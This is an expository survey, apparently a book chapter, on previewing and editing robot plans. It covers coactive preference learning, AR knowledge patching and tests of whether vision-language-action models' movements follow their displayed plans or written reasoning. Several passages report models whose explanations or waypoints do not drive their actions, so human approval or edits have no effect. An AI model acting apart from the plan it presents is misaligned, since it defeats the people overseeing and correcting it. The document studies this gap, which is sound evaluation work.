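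Four people with no experience of robots or programming used the system on four simulated tasks and completed 15 of the 16 attempts. Their paths were 36 to 69 per cent longer than an expert's, and they took 3 to 7.5 minutes per task on average. Without the system, the same four people completed none of the tasks, but they had to write robot code in Python. They could use the web and ChatGPT, and all gave up after about 11 minutes.

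The comparison therefore shows mainly that people who can't program find programming hard. It doesn't show whether the suggestions helped, because nobody used the same tools without them. Current coding assistants might close much of the gap. The software also announced each error as it happened, so participants didn't have to find the faults in a preview before repairing them.

### When words beat handles

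No study described here had people correct the same faults in a robot's plan once with words and once with handles. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*

 is the title of a 2026 paper that offered people both, although they were editing maps and not robot plans. Of the 2,946 edits that participants made, only 181 were typed requests. Fourteen of the 18 participants began with the on-screen controls, and some never typed a request at all. They often knew how to make a change by hand already, and describing it didn't feel any faster. They used words mainly for repetitive changes and for long series of edits. The count understates how useful words were, since one request can replace many small edits.

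The same division probably holds for robots. Handles suit changes to a place the user can point to, such as the spot where a cup should stand. Words suit a change that applies to several steps, such as moving all three release points because the bin is further left. They also suit adding a missing step or changing settings that have no visible handle, such as the arm's stiffness.

Seven of the ten people in Merlo and colleagues' study used their requests to name points on the tray for the sponge to touch, or to add points one at a time. A picture of the tray to tap on might have served them better than words. Two others asked the robot to clean the rest, which is hard to express by dragging a handle. An interface could combine handles and words, so that the user drags one release point and asks for the same change to the others.

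Both kinds of correction rely on a planner that builds the next movement from the user's input. A learned policy may produce the same movement no matter what the user changes on the display.

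## What a robot can learn from an edited plan

A user asks a robot to carry a cup of tea across a desk, and the preview shows the path passing over an open laptop. The user drags the path around the laptop and approves it. The tea arrives safely, but if the edit changed only that plan and not how the robot chooses paths, the next preview may well show the cup passing over the laptop again.

The user wants to teach the robot a preference about liquids and electronics, and the software needs somewhere to store it. Marking the laptop as an obstacle would be a clumsy way to make the correction last. The planner may already know where the laptop is, and the path doesn't hit it. A virtual block above the laptop would keep the tea away, but it would also make the robot take a longer path when carrying a dry sponge.

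### Scoring paths and updating the score

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, stored such preferences in a score. Their planner generates many paths for a task, and the software ranks them with a weighted sum:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature, a number that describes the path, such as how far the carried object tilts or how close it comes to the table. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature counts for or against the path. Some features pair a property of the carried object with a property of something near the path, such as "liquid" with "electronic", so the robot can learn to keep tea away from laptops without also rerouting sponges.

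The learning happens in a loop:

1. The planner samples a set of paths, and the software picks the one with the highest score.
2. The user either lets the robot carry out that path or supplies a better one.
3. If the user supplied a better path, the software adjusts the weights and the loop starts again.

The adjustment is a single line of arithmetic:

new weights = old weights + features of the edited path − features of the proposed path

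In coactive learning, the user only has to improve on the robot's proposed path, which is much easier than demonstrating a perfect one for an arm with seven joints. Jain and colleagues' users could watch the ranked paths on a screen and click the first that was better than the top one. They could also take hold of the Baxter robot's wrist, which made the arm feel weightless, and move a waypoint by hand.

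Suppose the robot scores a path on two features, its length in metres and the time it spends above the laptop in seconds. The starting weights are (−1, 0), so the robot avoids long paths and ignores the laptop. It proposes a path with the features (1.0, 0.6), and the user edits it into one with the features (1.3, 0). Adding the difference, (0.3, −0.6), to the starting weights gives new weights of (−0.7, −0.6).

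| | Length (m) | Time above laptop (s) | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed path | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.00 | −1.06 |
| Edited path | 1.3 | 0 | −1.30 | −0.91 |

The edited path now has the higher score, so the robot will choose it next time. The new weight on the laptop also applies to tasks the user has never edited, such as carrying the cup back.

### What the guarantee covers

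Jain and colleagues measure how well the robot is doing by its regret. For a single task, this is the difference between the score the user would give the best possible path and the score the user would give the robot's proposal. The software never sees the user's scores, but it is still possible to prove a limit on the average regret. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, give the limit after T rounds as

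average regret ≤ 2C‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT)

Here w* stands for the user's true weights, ‖w*‖ for their overall size, and C for a cap on the size of any path's features. The letter α is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. If the user would give the proposed path 2 points and the best possible path 10, an edit with an α of 0.25 has to be worth at least 4 points. If it is worth less, ξ is the shortfall.

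In the proof, each useful edit moves the learned weights toward the user's true weights by an amount equal to the improvement. The learned weights can't grow faster than √T over T rounds, so the total improvement is at most a multiple of √T. The average improvement per round is therefore at most a multiple of 1/√T.

Halving the first part of the limit therefore takes four times as many rounds. The quality of the edits matters as much. If a user's edits achieve a tenth of the possible improvement, reaching the same limit takes 25 times as many rounds as it would if they achieved half. The software doesn't need the value of this fraction, α, as Shivaswamy and Joachims showed for the original algorithm in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012).

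The guarantee holds only if the user's true score is a weighted sum of the features the robot uses. If the user dislikes the noise of a fast-moving elbow and no feature measures noise, the limit doesn't apply. The second part of the limit also never shrinks if the user makes a consistent mistake, such as misjudging depth and always placing the waypoint too low.

The proof also assumes that the proposed path scores at least as high as the edited one under the robot's current weights. This is true when the user picks a path from the ranked list, but may not be when the user moves a waypoint by hand, because the planner may never have sampled the new path, which might score higher than the proposed one.

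### What happened when people trained the robots

We can infer little about the first five edits from a limit that shrinks with √T, so the experiments matter more for everyday use. For the 2013 paper, an expert rated 1,300 paths for supermarket checkout tasks from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how highly each method ranked the best-rated paths. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, coactive learning averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds of feedback. A planner that ignored preferences scored 0.40, and hand-written rules scored 0.57. A method that learned from the same kind of feedback but treated every edit as the best possible path scored 0.45 because it accumulated contradictory examples.

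On a new task, a robot that had trained on other tasks started with better rankings than an untrained one, though the untrained robot caught up after more feedback. The advantage was harder to achieve when both the object and its surroundings were new.

Five people trained a Baxter robot on ten checkout tasks, such as moving eggs or a knife. They needed about three re-rankings and two arm adjustments per task, which took 5.5 minutes on average. They used re-ranking more for the easy tasks and moved the arm by hand more for the hard ones, where they wanted to correct one waypoint precisely.

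The study gives only weak evidence that the robot learned each person's own taste. Participants rated the paths learned by their own robot and by other participants' robots, and two of the five gave the other robots' paths the higher average rating. Most people probably agree about knives and eggs. If so, a shared set of weights would save each new user most of the training.

There is even less evidence about dragging waypoints on a screen. Jain and colleagues' 2016 paper includes a study in which two people trained a PR2 robot this way, because the PR2's arm is harder to move by hand than Baxter's. Both already knew the software, yet users still found it harder to correct a waypoint on the screen than by moving an arm. A person reviewing a preview on a monitor would face the same difficulty.

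### Lessons the user did not intend

The update in the tea example changed two weights, although the user cared about only one. The user never said that long paths were acceptable, but the detour happened to be longer, so the penalty for each extra metre of path fell from 1 to 0.7.

With only two features, the change is harmless when no laptop is around, because the robot still chooses the shortest path. It matters when the robot must weigh length against something else. Suppose the robot also has a penalty of 0.25 for each second it spends above a rug, and must choose between a direct path of 1 metre that crosses the rug for one second and a detour of 1.3 metres that avoids it. Before the edit, the direct path scored −1.25 and the detour −1.30, so the robot went straight across. The edit lowered the length penalty from 1 to 0.7 per metre, so the scores are now −0.95 and −0.91, and the robot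 goes around the rug, even though the person had only moved a cup away from a laptop.

Such errors can build up. If the user makes three more edits that each add 0.3 metres, to avoid a book, a phone and a plant, the weight on length rises to +0.2 and the robot starts to favour long paths even when there is nothing to avoid. The user will eventually notice and shorten some paths, which lowers the weight again but takes more editing.

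Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, faced the same problem when people pushed a robot arm while it was moving. Their robot treats each push as evidence about the person's goals and learns from it using a rule that they compare to coactive learning. A push usually changes more than the person wants, since it is hard to move one part of a jointed arm without disturbing the rest. They therefore restricted the rule so that the robot updates only the feature the person was most likely trying to correct.

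In the tea example, this would change only the laptop weight, because the edit changed the time above the laptop by 0.6 and the length by only 0.3. The laptop weight would become −0.6 and the length weight would stay at −1. The edited path would still score higher, at −1.30 against −1.36. Comparing the sizes of the changes makes sense only if the features are on a common scale. Otherwise, measuring the path in centimetres would make length look like the main change. A user who wants to change two things would also have to make two edits.

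The restriction doesn't help when the robot has no feature for what the user cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a person who keeps turning a cup upright while the robot has no feature for tilt. An ordinary learner attributes the pushes to a feature it does have, distance from the table, and changes how close it stays. The paper's method estimates how well the known features explain each push and learns little from those they explain badly. The robot still won't learn to keep the cup upright, but it is less likely to learn a false preference about the table.

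A robot can also compare several corrections to separate their purpose from their side effects. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that a series of corrections may carry more information than each one alone. If one edit makes the path longer and another makes it shorter, but both keep the tea away from the laptop, the person more likely cares about the laptop than about the length of the path.

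A robot can also learn from when a person steps in. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses 876 corrections by 120 people who interrupted a moving robot. The method assumes only that the person preferred the corrected movement to what the robot would have done next, and that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse in the person's view before the interruption. The way people corrected the robot was especially useful for working out their goal, and the timing was useful for predicting later corrections.

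Wang tested these predictions on recorded corrections, all made by people watching a robot in motion. A reviewer who stops an animated preview halfway would give similar information about timing, but one looking at a trail of ghost arms would not, because the whole path is visible at once.

The simplest safeguard is to show a new preview after every update, because one edit may not be enough to change the robot's plan, even when the arithmetic is correct. If the proposed path had crossed the laptop for 0.4 seconds instead of 0.6, the new weights would be (−0.7, −0.4). The path over the laptop would score −0.86 and the edited one −0.91, so the robot would propose the same path again. A second identical edit would fix this, but it would also cut the penalty on length from 0.7 to 0.4. Jain and colleagues' users repeated this cycle of previewing and editing until they were satisfied with the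 top path.

However, a preview of the same task can't show the detour around the rug. To show it, the software would have to replan a few tasks the user had already approved and display any whose paths had changed.

### Displaying and repairing what the robot has learned

Another way to avoid unintended lessons is to let the user edit the robot's knowledge directly. A list of 75 or more weights would mean nothing to most people, so the knowledge has to be in a form that a person can read.

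In *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used 20 recordings of a person's hand to teach a Baxter robot to open bottles. Their software divided the task into seven actions, such as grasping, twisting and pulling, and arranged them in a branching graph. Some points in the graph list actions to perform in order, and others list alternatives, each with a probability. A HoloLens headset displays the graph, highlights the branch the robot is following, and draws arrows for the forces at the gripper.

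The robot could open an ordinary bottle, but it mostly failed with medicine bottles whose lids have to be pressed down while turning. The hand recordings didn't capture the pressure, so the graph had no action for it. In the headset, a user saw that the twist applied little downward force. The user dragged a virtual gripper downward to create a "push" action and added it to the graph as an alternative to the twist. The user also saw from the arrows that the robot's "grasp" and "pinch" were identical, and deleted one.

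| | Ordinary bottle | Medicine bottle A | Medicine bottle B | Medicine bottle C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success before the repair | 90% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Success after the repair | 80% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

The repair stays in the graph and works on all three medicine bottles, whereas an edit to one path would have opened only one. Liu and colleagues don't say how many attempts these percentages are based on, and nobody outside the team tried the system. Their users found the fault by watching the robot fail. Someone who knew about safety lids could have noticed the missing push by reading the graph beforehand, but the study didn't test this.

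A follow-up, *Patching interpretable And-Or-Graph knowledge representation using augmented reality* (2021), reports experiments in which explanations based on the graph built more trust than other kinds did. Trust is useful only if the robot deserves it, so it does not help a reviewer when the graph is missing a step.

*ARC-LfD* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to movements. A person guides the arm through a task eight times. The software lines up the recordings and divides them into keyframes, which are stages of the movement, each with a range of positions that the gripper may take. To carry out the task, the robot picks a position from each keyframe and plans a path from one to the next.

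In the headset, the user sees a virtual gripper at each keyframe, coloured from green to grey to show the order. The user can then add one of three rules to any keyframe:

- A height rule, drawn as a flat plane, keeps the gripper above or below a certain level.
- An orientation rule, drawn as a cone and fan, limits how far the gripper may turn.
- An over-under rule, drawn as a cylinder, keeps the gripper above a chosen spot.

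A gripper that breaks a rule turns red. When the user sends the rules to the robot, the software discards the positions that break them, recalculates the ranges from the rest, and displays the new movement. The user can repeat this until the preview looks right. The update changes only the keyframes that the user selected, so a height rule in the middle of the path doesn't change the grasp.

Luebbers and colleagues tried the system on three changes to a task: a crate turned sideways, a stack of foam blocks in the middle of the table, and a bowl in a new place. The robot adapted to each without another demonstration. Viewing, editing and approving a movement took about two minutes on average. The only user was a member of the research team, so a novice would probably take longer.

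The method also needs enough variety in the original demonstrations. If the person always held the box the same way, the software has few positions to keep after the user asks for a different angle. Like *ERUPT*'s virtual blocks, a height rule stays in place until the user deletes it, even if somebody has cleared the table.

### Letting demonstrators see the robot's version

A preview can also help before the robot has learned anything, by showing a person giving a demonstration how the robot would carry out the same movement. Recording demonstrations with bare hands is much cheaper than recording them by steering a real robot, but a human hand can move in ways that a robot arm can't.

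Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ARMADA* with Apple's Vision Pro headset. The headset tracks the wearer's wrists and fingers, and a simulated pair of robot arms follows them 30 times a second. The wearer sees the virtual arms drawn over their own hands and can slow down or change the angle of a grasp if the arms can't keep up.

Fifteen people, from complete beginners to robotics experts, pulled a tissue from a box, put a soft toy in a carton and wiped a table with both hands. They did each task five times in each of three conditions, which made 675 demonstrations. In the first condition they saw no robot and moved naturally. In the second they saw a virtual robot, and in the third it was hidden and they had to imagine how it would respond. The researchers replayed every recorded movement on real robot arms and counted how often the task succeeded.

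| | Tissue | Toy | Wiping | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot shown | 2.7% | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Virtual robot shown | 78.7% | 48.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Robot hidden again | 37.3% | 16.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |

The jump from 1.3 to 71.1 per cent overstates what the display did by itself. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they saw the robot. The instructions also changed, from moving naturally to controlling the robot. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because the instructions were the same, and the success rate was roughly twice as high with the display. Practice can't explain that difference, since people had the most practice when the robot was hidden again, although they may have been tired by then.

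The improvement from the first row to the last suggests that people had learned something about the robot. Many said they could still picture the virtual arms after the display was turned off. Small errors in position caused most of the failed replays with the display on, partly because depth is hard to judge in a headset. The toy needed the most precision and had the lowest success rate in every condition.

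Nechyporenko and colleagues replayed recorded movements with the tissue box, toy and cloth back in their original positions each time, and left training a robot on the recordings to future work. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) describes a system that does include this training. People demonstrate tasks by moving a virtual robot, and robots that learned from these demonstrations did about as well as robots that learned from demonstrations on a physical arm. People can also use a virtual robot to demonstrate what not to do, such as hitting a person, which nobody could safely demonstrate with a real one.

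In ARCADE, another 2024 system, the person's review helps decide what the robot trains on. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) reports that the software generates variations on a single demonstration, which the user and an automatic similarity check filter before training. A robot trained this way to pour succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. A mistake in this review can do more harm than approving a single plan that breaks a bowl, because a bad path in the training data can affect everything the robot learns from that data.

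## Whether the robot does what the preview showed

A person who approves, edits or teaches through a preview assumes that the robot will carry out the plan it displays. When the robot uses a classical planner, as the Baxter system does, the arm's movement nearly always matches the preview. But a learned policy can compute the display and the movement partly separately, and in recent experiments some robots' movements barely changed when somebody changed the plan.

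### When the preview is the command

In the Baxter system, the headset draws the arm using the same list of joint angles that the arm then follows. If the forearm clears a spot on the table by 10 centimetres in the drawing, it will clear it by about 10 centimetres in reality, apart from any error caused by the headset's drift.

The outcome can still differ from what the user expected. If somebody moves the cup 4 centimetres after the software has planned the path, the arm will go exactly where the drawing showed and close its gripper beside the cup. If the cameras missed the bowl, the arm may hit it. The cup can also slip out of the gripper, because the list sets the positions of the joints but not of the cup. The arm will then continue to the box and open its empty gripper there.

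Contact can also push the robot off its planned path. In *DreamTrajectory*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a robot arm on a moving base strayed from its commands during jobs such as opening a fridge. Over 4,096 short movements, the gripper was on average 24 centimetres from where it would have been if the base and joints had obeyed their commands perfectly. They attribute such gaps to contact with objects, collisions between parts of the arm, and errors in the controller that turns commands into motion. A small neural network trained on recordings of the robot's successes and failures predicted the gripper's position with an average error of 2.8 centimetres. A fixed arm moving through empty air should stay much closer to its commands, but a preview of a mobile robot pulling on a door needs a predictor of this kind.

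### Why a learned policy has no path to show

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some or all of it, takes new pictures, and feeds them to the model to get the next chunk. When the user at the kitchen table wants to inspect the path over the bowl, that part of the path doesn't exist yet. The model will produce it from pictures taken when the arm gets there.

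The two-armed robot in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) moves for about half a second on each plan before it requests another. A ten-second movement therefore involves about 20 plans, too many for a person to review each one.

A designer could instead run the policy in a simulator first and show the user the whole simulated movement. But the simulated pictures will differ from the real ones, and many VLAs also start each chunk from random numbers, which they refine into a movement, so the same picture and request can lead to different movements. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, reran 390 failed attempts by three general-purpose VLAs in a simulator, changing only the random seed, and 28.2 per cent succeeded. Simulated successes may likewise not repeat.

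### What designers can show instead

One substitute is text. In embodied chain-of-thought, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes out the task, a plan, the current subtask, a rough movement command and the locations of visible objects before each action. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast ECoT* that the plan changed by only 8.4 per cent on average from one step to the next, so a person could read it once and then watch the subtask line.

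Writing everything anew took about 5 seconds per step. Duan and colleagues cut this to 0.7 seconds by reusing old text and updating it in the background while the robot acts. In this faster version, the robot may act on a new picture while the text still describes an earlier one.

MolmoAct, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, estimates the depth of the scene, draws the gripper's planned route as a line on the camera image, and then outputs the movements. The user can draw a different line for the model to use, which is as direct as dragging a waypoint. The line shows the route, which an instruction like "pick up the cup" leaves out. But the line is two-dimensional, so a route over a bowl can look the same as a route behind it, and it doesn't show where the robot's elbow will go.

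A model can also output waypoints in space, which a headset could draw the way it draws a planner's path. The planner in Xie and colleagues' system outputs up to seven waypoints at a time, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. Yang and colleagues' model generates a path for the gripper together with the movements that should produce it. Information flows only from the path to the movements, so the path can guide the movements rather than just describe them afterwards.

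The fullest substitute is a predicted video of what the robot's cameras will see. Some models calculate their movements from such a video, so it is part of the control system as well as something a person could watch. *Revision, Not Restart* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong prediction, in which the video shows the gripper making contact while the real arm, which had been held still for eight time steps, is still approaching. The paper's system compares the prediction with new camera images, then keeps the video, revises it or generates another. This raised the success rate by 8.2 percentage points on one set of simulated tasks and 4.9 on another, compared with generating a new video every time.

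This ability to revise helps with the task but complicates approval. The system may revise its plan after carrying out the first quarter of each predicted video, so a user who approved the whole video might see the robot follow only that quarter. Similarly, a user who approved Xie and colleagues' seven waypoints might see the robot follow only the first, since their real robot plans again after reaching it.

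### Two tests of a faithful preview

For a preview to be faithful, the robot's movement has to match the displayed plan, and changing the plan has to change the movement accordingly.

A robot can pass the match test but fail the edit test. Suppose a robot has learned to put any cup it sees in the box, and also to write "I will put the cup in the box". The text matches the movement every time. If the user changes "box" to "bowl", the robot still puts the cup in the box, because its movement doesn't depend on the text.

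Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict mathematical version of the edit test. They studied driving models, which write their reasoning in three steps: a description of the scene, a reason for the next manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre itself, such as keeping to the lane or turning right. For a model with K steps, the condition is

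p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁ … zₖ₋₁) = E[ p(a | z_K) ]

Here o is what the cameras see, z₁ to z_K are the written steps, and a is the movement. The expression do(zₖ = z′ₖ) means that someone overwrites step k with new text. The left side is the probability of each movement after that change. On the right, the model writes the remaining steps so that they follow from the new text. E averages the probability of each movement given the last step alone, over the versions of those steps that the model might write.

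The camera picture, o, appears on the left but not on the right, so the two sides can be equal only if the picture affects the movement solely through the text. If someone overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the car then has to turn right, even if the picture alone would have led it to stay in its lane.

Taken literally, this condition is too strict for most robots. "Pick up the cup" doesn't include the cup's location, so an arm that used only the text couldn't find it. For a preview to be useful, the robot's movement after an edit must carry out the edited plan, but the robot can still use its cameras to fill in details the plan doesn't specify.

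Foutter and colleagues also distinguish functional written reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrives at the movement. A model that drives better when it writes explanations may still write explanations that reflect little of why it turned.

Foutter and colleagues tested whether better explanations go with better paths by comparing two versions of a driving model from the Alpamayo family, one from before and one from after training that rewarded better driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations really differed and whether each fitted the picture. The later version often planned a better path even where its explanation was unchanged or worse. The researchers call the link between explanations and paths inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes divided into several groups. They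 also did not edit the explanations to see whether the paths changed. Their results therefore show that paths can improve without explanations improving, but not that the explanations have no effect on the paths.

They then trained a driving model with an extra reward for keeping its text and path consistent, and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Its path matched the stated manoeuvre in 82.5 per cent of cases, compared with 73.6 per cent for a model trained only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4 per cent larger. Even with the extra reward, more than one path in six seemed to contradict the manoeuvre that a passenger would have read. Another AI model judged whether the path and text matched. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of a sample, so some of the apparent contradictions are probably its mistakes.

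The contradictions between text and path can be serious. In one test, the researchers edited a cyclist into a picture of the road. The model trained for accurate paths generated text saying it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Across 66 pictures with added hazards, the model trained for consistency responded properly in both text and path 1.6 times as often as a leading driving model. That was about 5 scenes against 3, so the test is weak evidence that the training helps and better evidence that every model did badly.

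This kind of consistency addresses only the match test. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a model could calculate its path directly from the picture and write a matching explanation beside it.

### Checking movements against the stated plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make a robot pass the match test without retraining it. Their VLA writes a plan that states what it has done so far and what it needs to do next. When the VLA was trained on their smallest dataset and given familiar tasks, this text was always correct, so a person reviewing it would have been right to approve it. Most failures came from the movements. For example, the text might name a can of soup while the gripper went for the cream cheese.

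Their system adds a check before each stretch of movement:

1. The model writes the next step and generates ten candidate movements for it, which differ because of the random numbers.
2. A simulator plays each candidate to the end of the step.
3. GPT-4o compares the final simulated picture with the written step and reports whether the movement achieved it.
4. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

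With this check, the robot succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks. The paper reports gains over earlier methods of up to 15 per cent when the task combined familiar skills in a new way, and of over 17 per cent when the camera angle and background changed, though the success rate with those changes was still only 45 per cent. The check can't help if none of the ten candidates is good.

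All of these tests took place in simulation, where the checker could predict each movement by running copies of the same simulator. Real objects have no such perfect copy, and Yang and colleagues' system gives some idea of how much such checking helps when the prediction is imperfect. It generates 29 variations on the original movement, predicts the path that each of the 30 would produce, and picks one that stays smooth and close to the planned path. On a real robot, this raised the average success rate over three tasks from 81.7 to 90 per cent, or from 49 to 54 successes in 60 attempts. The result is encouraging, but there were too few attempts to be sure of the size of the gain, and success rates don't measure how closely the gripper followed the planned path.

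GPT-4o receives only the starting and final pictures, and the written step describes only the result. If the robot carried the tea over the laptop on its way to the right place, the check would still pass, so a user who cares about the route would need another check for it.

The method could also help with the edit test, although Wu and colleagues didn't try this. If the user changed "soup" to "butter", the check would reject every candidate that fetched the soup. The edit would work if at least one candidate fetched the butter.

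### Erasing the plan to see whether it matters

Xie and colleagues ran a direct edit test on a robot that plans in waypoints. They adapted π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, so that one part of the model writes the waypoints and another, the executor, turns each waypoint into movements. The executor also receives the camera images and the user's instruction, so it could do the task without using the waypoints.

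To find out whether it used them, they kept the pictures, the instruction and the random numbers the same and replaced each waypoint's target position with the position the arm was already in. The plan now told the arm to stay where it was. They measured the effect as a ratio, the sensitivity S:

S = typical change in the movement when the waypoint changes ÷ typical change when only the random numbers change

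An S of 100 per cent means that changing the waypoint matters as much as an ordinary random variation. A second measure, the utility U, is how many percentage points the success rate fell when the targets were erased throughout a task.

| Version of the executor | S when the target is erased | Success with the plan intact | Fall in success when the target is erased (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0 points |
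| Target fed directly into every layer | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| The same, with limits on its influence | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The target had almost no effect on the original executor's movements, which depended instead on the main camera picture and the instruction. Swapping the picture changed the movements by 281 per cent of the random variation, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158 per cent. The executor still succeeded 91 per cent of the time, probably because both parts of the model had learned from the same demonstrations and usually headed for the same place. A person comparing the displayed waypoints with the movement might therefore have concluded that the robot was following its plan.

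The second row shows why high sensitivity isn't enough. In the training data, the distance to the target is nearly the sum of the movements the executor must produce, so the executor could learn to copy the distance without looking at the pictures. The resulting robot responded strongly to its plan but failed in 85 per cent of its attempts, always by running out of time. Xie and colleagues' final version lets the target influence only the early, rough stage of generating a movement. During training, they also added random errors to the target and sometimes left it out, so that the executor still had to use the pictures.

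Even the final version succeeded in about 89 per cent of attempts with every target erased. This makes the robot robust to a bad plan, but it also means the robot may follow the pictures rather than a user's edit. The experiment only removed targets, so we don't know whether the arm would reach a waypoint that a user had dragged 10 centimetres to the left. The researchers ran the erasure test only in simulation, on one design, and trained each version once.

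Designers can avoid the problem by giving the model's waypoints to ordinary software that joins them with a smooth curve. Xie and colleagues list *NoTVLA* (2025) as one such system. Dragging a waypoint then always changes the path, as with a classical planner. But a fixed curve can't adjust to what the cameras record between waypoints, so Xie and colleagues use a learned executor.

Duan and colleagues tested written reasoning in a similar way. They made the model act after writing only its first few lines and measured how much the action differed from the one it chose after writing everything. A larger difference suggests the later lines affect the action. The version that updates its text in the background generally showed smaller differences than the original, so its movements seem to depend less on the text a person would read. Cutting the text short can show that it has some effect, but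 not that the robot would follow the text if somebody changed it.

### Corrections in words

Most users would correct a VLA by typing or speaking. Park and colleagues tested whether this works. They distinguish instructions about what to do, such as putting the carrot on the plate, from instructions about how to do it, such as picking up the carrot by the green end. Someone who has just seen a bad preview usually wants to say how the robot should do the task.

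The researchers collected failed attempts by five VLAs at simulated pick-and-place tasks. An AI model wrote a correction of one or two sentences from a video of each failure. In a manual check, 44 of 50 sampled corrections fitted the failure. The researchers then reran each attempt from the same starting point in three ways: with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction added to the instruction, and with a reversed correction (for example, "left" instead of "right").

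| Models | Failed attempts | Recovered by a plain retry | Recovered with the correction | Recovered with the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Trying again without a correction worked better than explaining the mistake. This comparison is a little unfair to the corrections, because the corrected attempts kept the random seed that had led to the failure, so a robot that ignored the words would tend to fail the same way again. Comparing the real corrections with reversed ones is more informative. The real corrections were only one percentage point better for the general models, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the five models.

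Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. A typical recording pairs one sentence with a whole episode, so a model can learn to use language only to identify the task. They retrained the models on sentences that described the movement in each part of an episode. The gripper then moved further in the corrected direction than in the reversed one in about 84 per cent of cases, compared with about 53 per cent for models retrained on the original sentences and 50 per cent by chance. But corrections recovered 12.1 per cent of failures, fewer than the 14.4 per cent recovered by a plain retry.

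The retrained models also didn't follow less familiar kinds of instruction. In one task, a transparent barrier that the cameras couldn't see blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction specified which side was open. In every model's successful attempts, the gripper always passed over the barrier. In another task, the models grasped the end of the carrot named in the instruction about as often as expected by chance. Phrases such as "the green end" rarely appeared in the retraining sentences, whereas directions of movement were common.

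"Carry the tea around the laptop" is an instruction of this kind, so these results are a reason to doubt that people can reliably correct a VLA's preview in words. But they come from one simulated robot doing short tasks, and an AI model wrote the corrections. People might write better ones, and newer VLAs might follow them. Spoken corrections worked much better in Merlo and colleagues' system, but its language model rewrote a plan that ordinary software carried out.

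### What an approval is worth

With a planner like Baxter's, approving a preview fixes the arm's whole path, and the main remaining risk is that the scene differs from the software's model of it. If a robot's movement doesn't match its preview, the user has approved only what the robot was meant to do.

In the earlier example, a reviewer with a headset cut the share of bad plans that the robot carried out by about three quarters, from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Now suppose that the robot departs from its displayed plan in 10 per cent of runs and that half of these departures do some damage. Then 9.5 per cent of runs go wrong without a review and 6.1 per cent with one, so the same reviewer prevents only about a third of the bad outcomes. Most of the rest happen after approval, and only somebody watching the arm with a stop button could prevent them.

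If a robot passes the match test but fails the edit test, users can still rely on approving or vetoing its plans, because an unedited plan predicts the movement and a veto keeps the arm still. They can't rely on editing. A user might see that the planned path carries tea over a laptop, redraw the path and approve the new one, and the robot would still carry the tea over the laptop. Without the editing tool, the same user would have vetoed the plan. Until a robot has passed the edit test, its software should treat every edit as a veto.

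Anyone who sets up such a robot can run a simple version of the test by putting a blue cup and a red cup on the table, waiting for a plan to fetch the blue one, changing "blue" to "red", and seeing where the arm goes. A robot that chose between the cups at random would pass ten such trials in a row about once in a thousand times. The trials need to cover the kinds of edit that people will make, because Park and colleagues' retrained models followed "left" and "right" but not "the green end".

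The software can also check the match during the movement by predicting the path that each new action chunk will produce, comparing it with the approved path, and stopping the arm if the gap is too large. Yang and colleagues' predictor was wrong by 2.8 centimetres on average, so a much tighter limit would often stop the arm when nothing was wrong. A limit of 5 or 10 centimetres would keep tea away from a laptop, but it would not protect a bowl that the arm is supposed to clear by 1 centimetre.

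## What review costs in time and when to ask for it

If a robot asks for approval 50 times a day and each preview takes 12 seconds to judge, its user spends ten minutes a day on review, mostly on plans that were fine. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the plans are bad, how many of the bad ones the user catches, and how much trouble a failure would cause.

### Where the time goes

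Novices using a headset in the Baxter experiment took about 12 seconds to read the preview of each arm movement. People also reported a higher workload when they had *SHRIMP*'s full set of editing tools.

The robot stands idle while the user reads the plan. If the user has nothing else to do, the robot's idle time and the user's reading time are the same 12 seconds and shouldn't be counted twice. But if the user is in another room, the robot may wait five minutes for 12 seconds of reading, and communication delay with a distant robot adds to the wait.

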